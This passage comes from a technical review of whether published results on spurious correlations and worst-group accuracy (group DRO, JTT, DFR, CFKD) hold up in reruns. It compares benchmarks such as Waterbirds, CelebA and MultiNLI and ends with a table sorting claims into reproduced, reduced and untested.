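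Better pretraining doesn't consistently help JTT either. With the hashtag network on Waterbirds, JTT was slightly worse than ERM. On CivilComments, DFR's lead over ERM grew from 3.5 points with BERT to 5.1 with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on much more text.

These figures have no error bars, and the noise may be large. One ERM network reached 76.5% on Waterbirds here, while the same type of network averaged 69.1% in the main experiments. To and colleagues found on CheXpert that training after pretraining matters too.

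### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

Even a result that others can reproduce may not carry over to another dataset. Bell and colleagues took the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published and measured how well the methods' results agreed between each pair of benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds agreed only mildly with those on CelebA and disagreed outright with those on NICO++. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The results in *WILDS* showed similar disagreements.

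That reversal depends on group labels. It appeared when the methods had the true groups for training, with DFR scoring 91.0% on Waterbirds and 23.7% on NICO++. In the same benchmark's results without any group labels, DFR used classes in place of groups and came first on both datasets, with 89.0% and 38.0%. The worst group in NICO++ also seems to have very few test images, so the ranking on that dataset is noisy. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, did best on Waterbirds.

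They propose three tests that a benchmark for spurious correlations should pass:

- *ERM failure*: ERM's accuracy should differ between groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: a benchmark should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem. They compare benchmarks by K, their measure of how much a spurious correlation adds to a task's difficulty, and check whether agreement falls as the difference in K grows. A higher value means a steeper fall.

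| | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals and plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. MultiNLI and the dataset of animals and plants, which has no usable shortcut, pass the first two but fail the third.

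Label-free methods recover the least of the gap on MultiNLI, so dropping that benchmark would make them look better. But the evidence against it is weak. K is not comparable between text and image networks, and the only other text benchmark in the study by Bell and colleagues is CivilComments, so there are almost no similar benchmarks to compare MultiNLI with. Even if MultiNLI is a poor test of spurious correlations, it may still be a good test of whether a method helps a small group.

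Four methods had consistently high worst-group accuracy across the benchmarks: group DRO, loss reweighting, resampling and classifier retraining (CRT), which refits the final classifier on balanced data. The last three appear to have balanced groups and not just classes, so their results are not evidence for label-free training. In the same study, group DRO scored 75.6% on MultiNLI, close to the 76.0% Yang and colleagues got with the true groups and well above the 69.3% they got with classes as groups.

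Yang and colleagues found that the three balancing methods do worse without group labels. Averaged over the four standard benchmarks, classifier retraining falls from 77.2% with group labels to 69.8% without them, resampling from 77.7% to 68.0%, and loss reweighting from 79.5% to 66.2%. Part of each drop comes from tuning, because the higher scores come from models chosen on the test set. Classifier retraining without group labels still closes 39% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while JTT scores below ERM.

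For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating K and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the nearest value. They tested this on eight datasets, including photographs of household objects from different parts of the world. Following the advice gained an average of 0.3 points over always using the method with the best average across all benchmarks. Results ranged from 3.6 points worse to 2.2 points better. Calculating K requires group labels, so the advice is of little use to someone without them.

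### Correcting a biased model with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tests a harder situation than the standard benchmarks. Its training and validation sets are small and contain the same very strong correlation, so both have few minority examples. Each dataset has two versions, one with the spurious feature distributed symmetrically across the classes and one asymmetrically.

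The study compares group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions. Two of these find the direction in the network's features that represents the spurious feature, then remove it or penalize the model for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each picture just enough to change the model's prediction. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model, then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

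The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved models most consistently. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two researchers, also developed CFKD, so this is not a fully independent test of that method. CFKD needs no group labels, but its teacher has to recognise that the spurious feature is irrelevant, and this is much of the information that group labels provide.

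All the other methods need group labels, so the researchers ran each of them twice, with true labels and with inferred ones. They inferred the labels with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that drove each prediction. SpRAy struggled where people would most need it, with complex features and severe imbalance.

The study also found that tuning was unreliable when the validation set had too few minority examples. For example, suppose a minority group has two validation images, and one model classifies 90% of such images correctly while another classifies 60% correctly. If their errors are independent, the better model scores higher only 55% of the time. The two tie 38% of the time, and the worse model scores higher the remaining 7%.

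The study provides little evidence about whether the published group DRO scores are right. The researchers applied group DRO to an already biased model, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training on the task. The researchers did not test JTT.

### Reproduced, reduced and untested claims

The table sorts the main claims by how well they held up in reruns by Idrissi and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues. Where it gives two results, the one from Idrissi and colleagues comes first.

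| Claim | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO reaches 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI | reproduced | 86.9% and 78.0%; 89.0% and 76.0% |
| Group DRO clearly beats ERM on MultiNLI | reproduced | leads of 10.4 and 6.5 points, against 9.8 originally |
| JTT needs group labels for tuning | reproduced | below ERM without them in both reruns |
| Class resampling does at least as well as JTT on average | reproduced | ahead by 2.1 and 4.6 points |
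| JTT closes most of the gap | reduced | 9% and 19%, against 78% |
| JTT clearly beats CVaR DRO | reduced | no difference in the second rerun; the first did not test CVaR DRO |
| Group DRO reaches 91.4% on Waterbirds | reduced | 87.1% and 78.6% |
| JTT reaches 81.1% on CelebA with its original settings | untested | the first search probably missed these settings and the second excluded them |
| CnC, AFR, NSF and SAGE come close to group DRO | untested | neither rerun includes these methods |
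| Better pretraining reduces group DRO's lead over ERM | untested | the pretraining experiments used DFR instead of group DRO |

Most of the highest published scores come from newer methods and are results that others have not yet rerun. JTT's record is a reason to be careful with these scores, but it does not show that they are wrong. A useful rerun would tune ERM as thoroughly as the new method, include class resampling, and repeat the selected settings several times.
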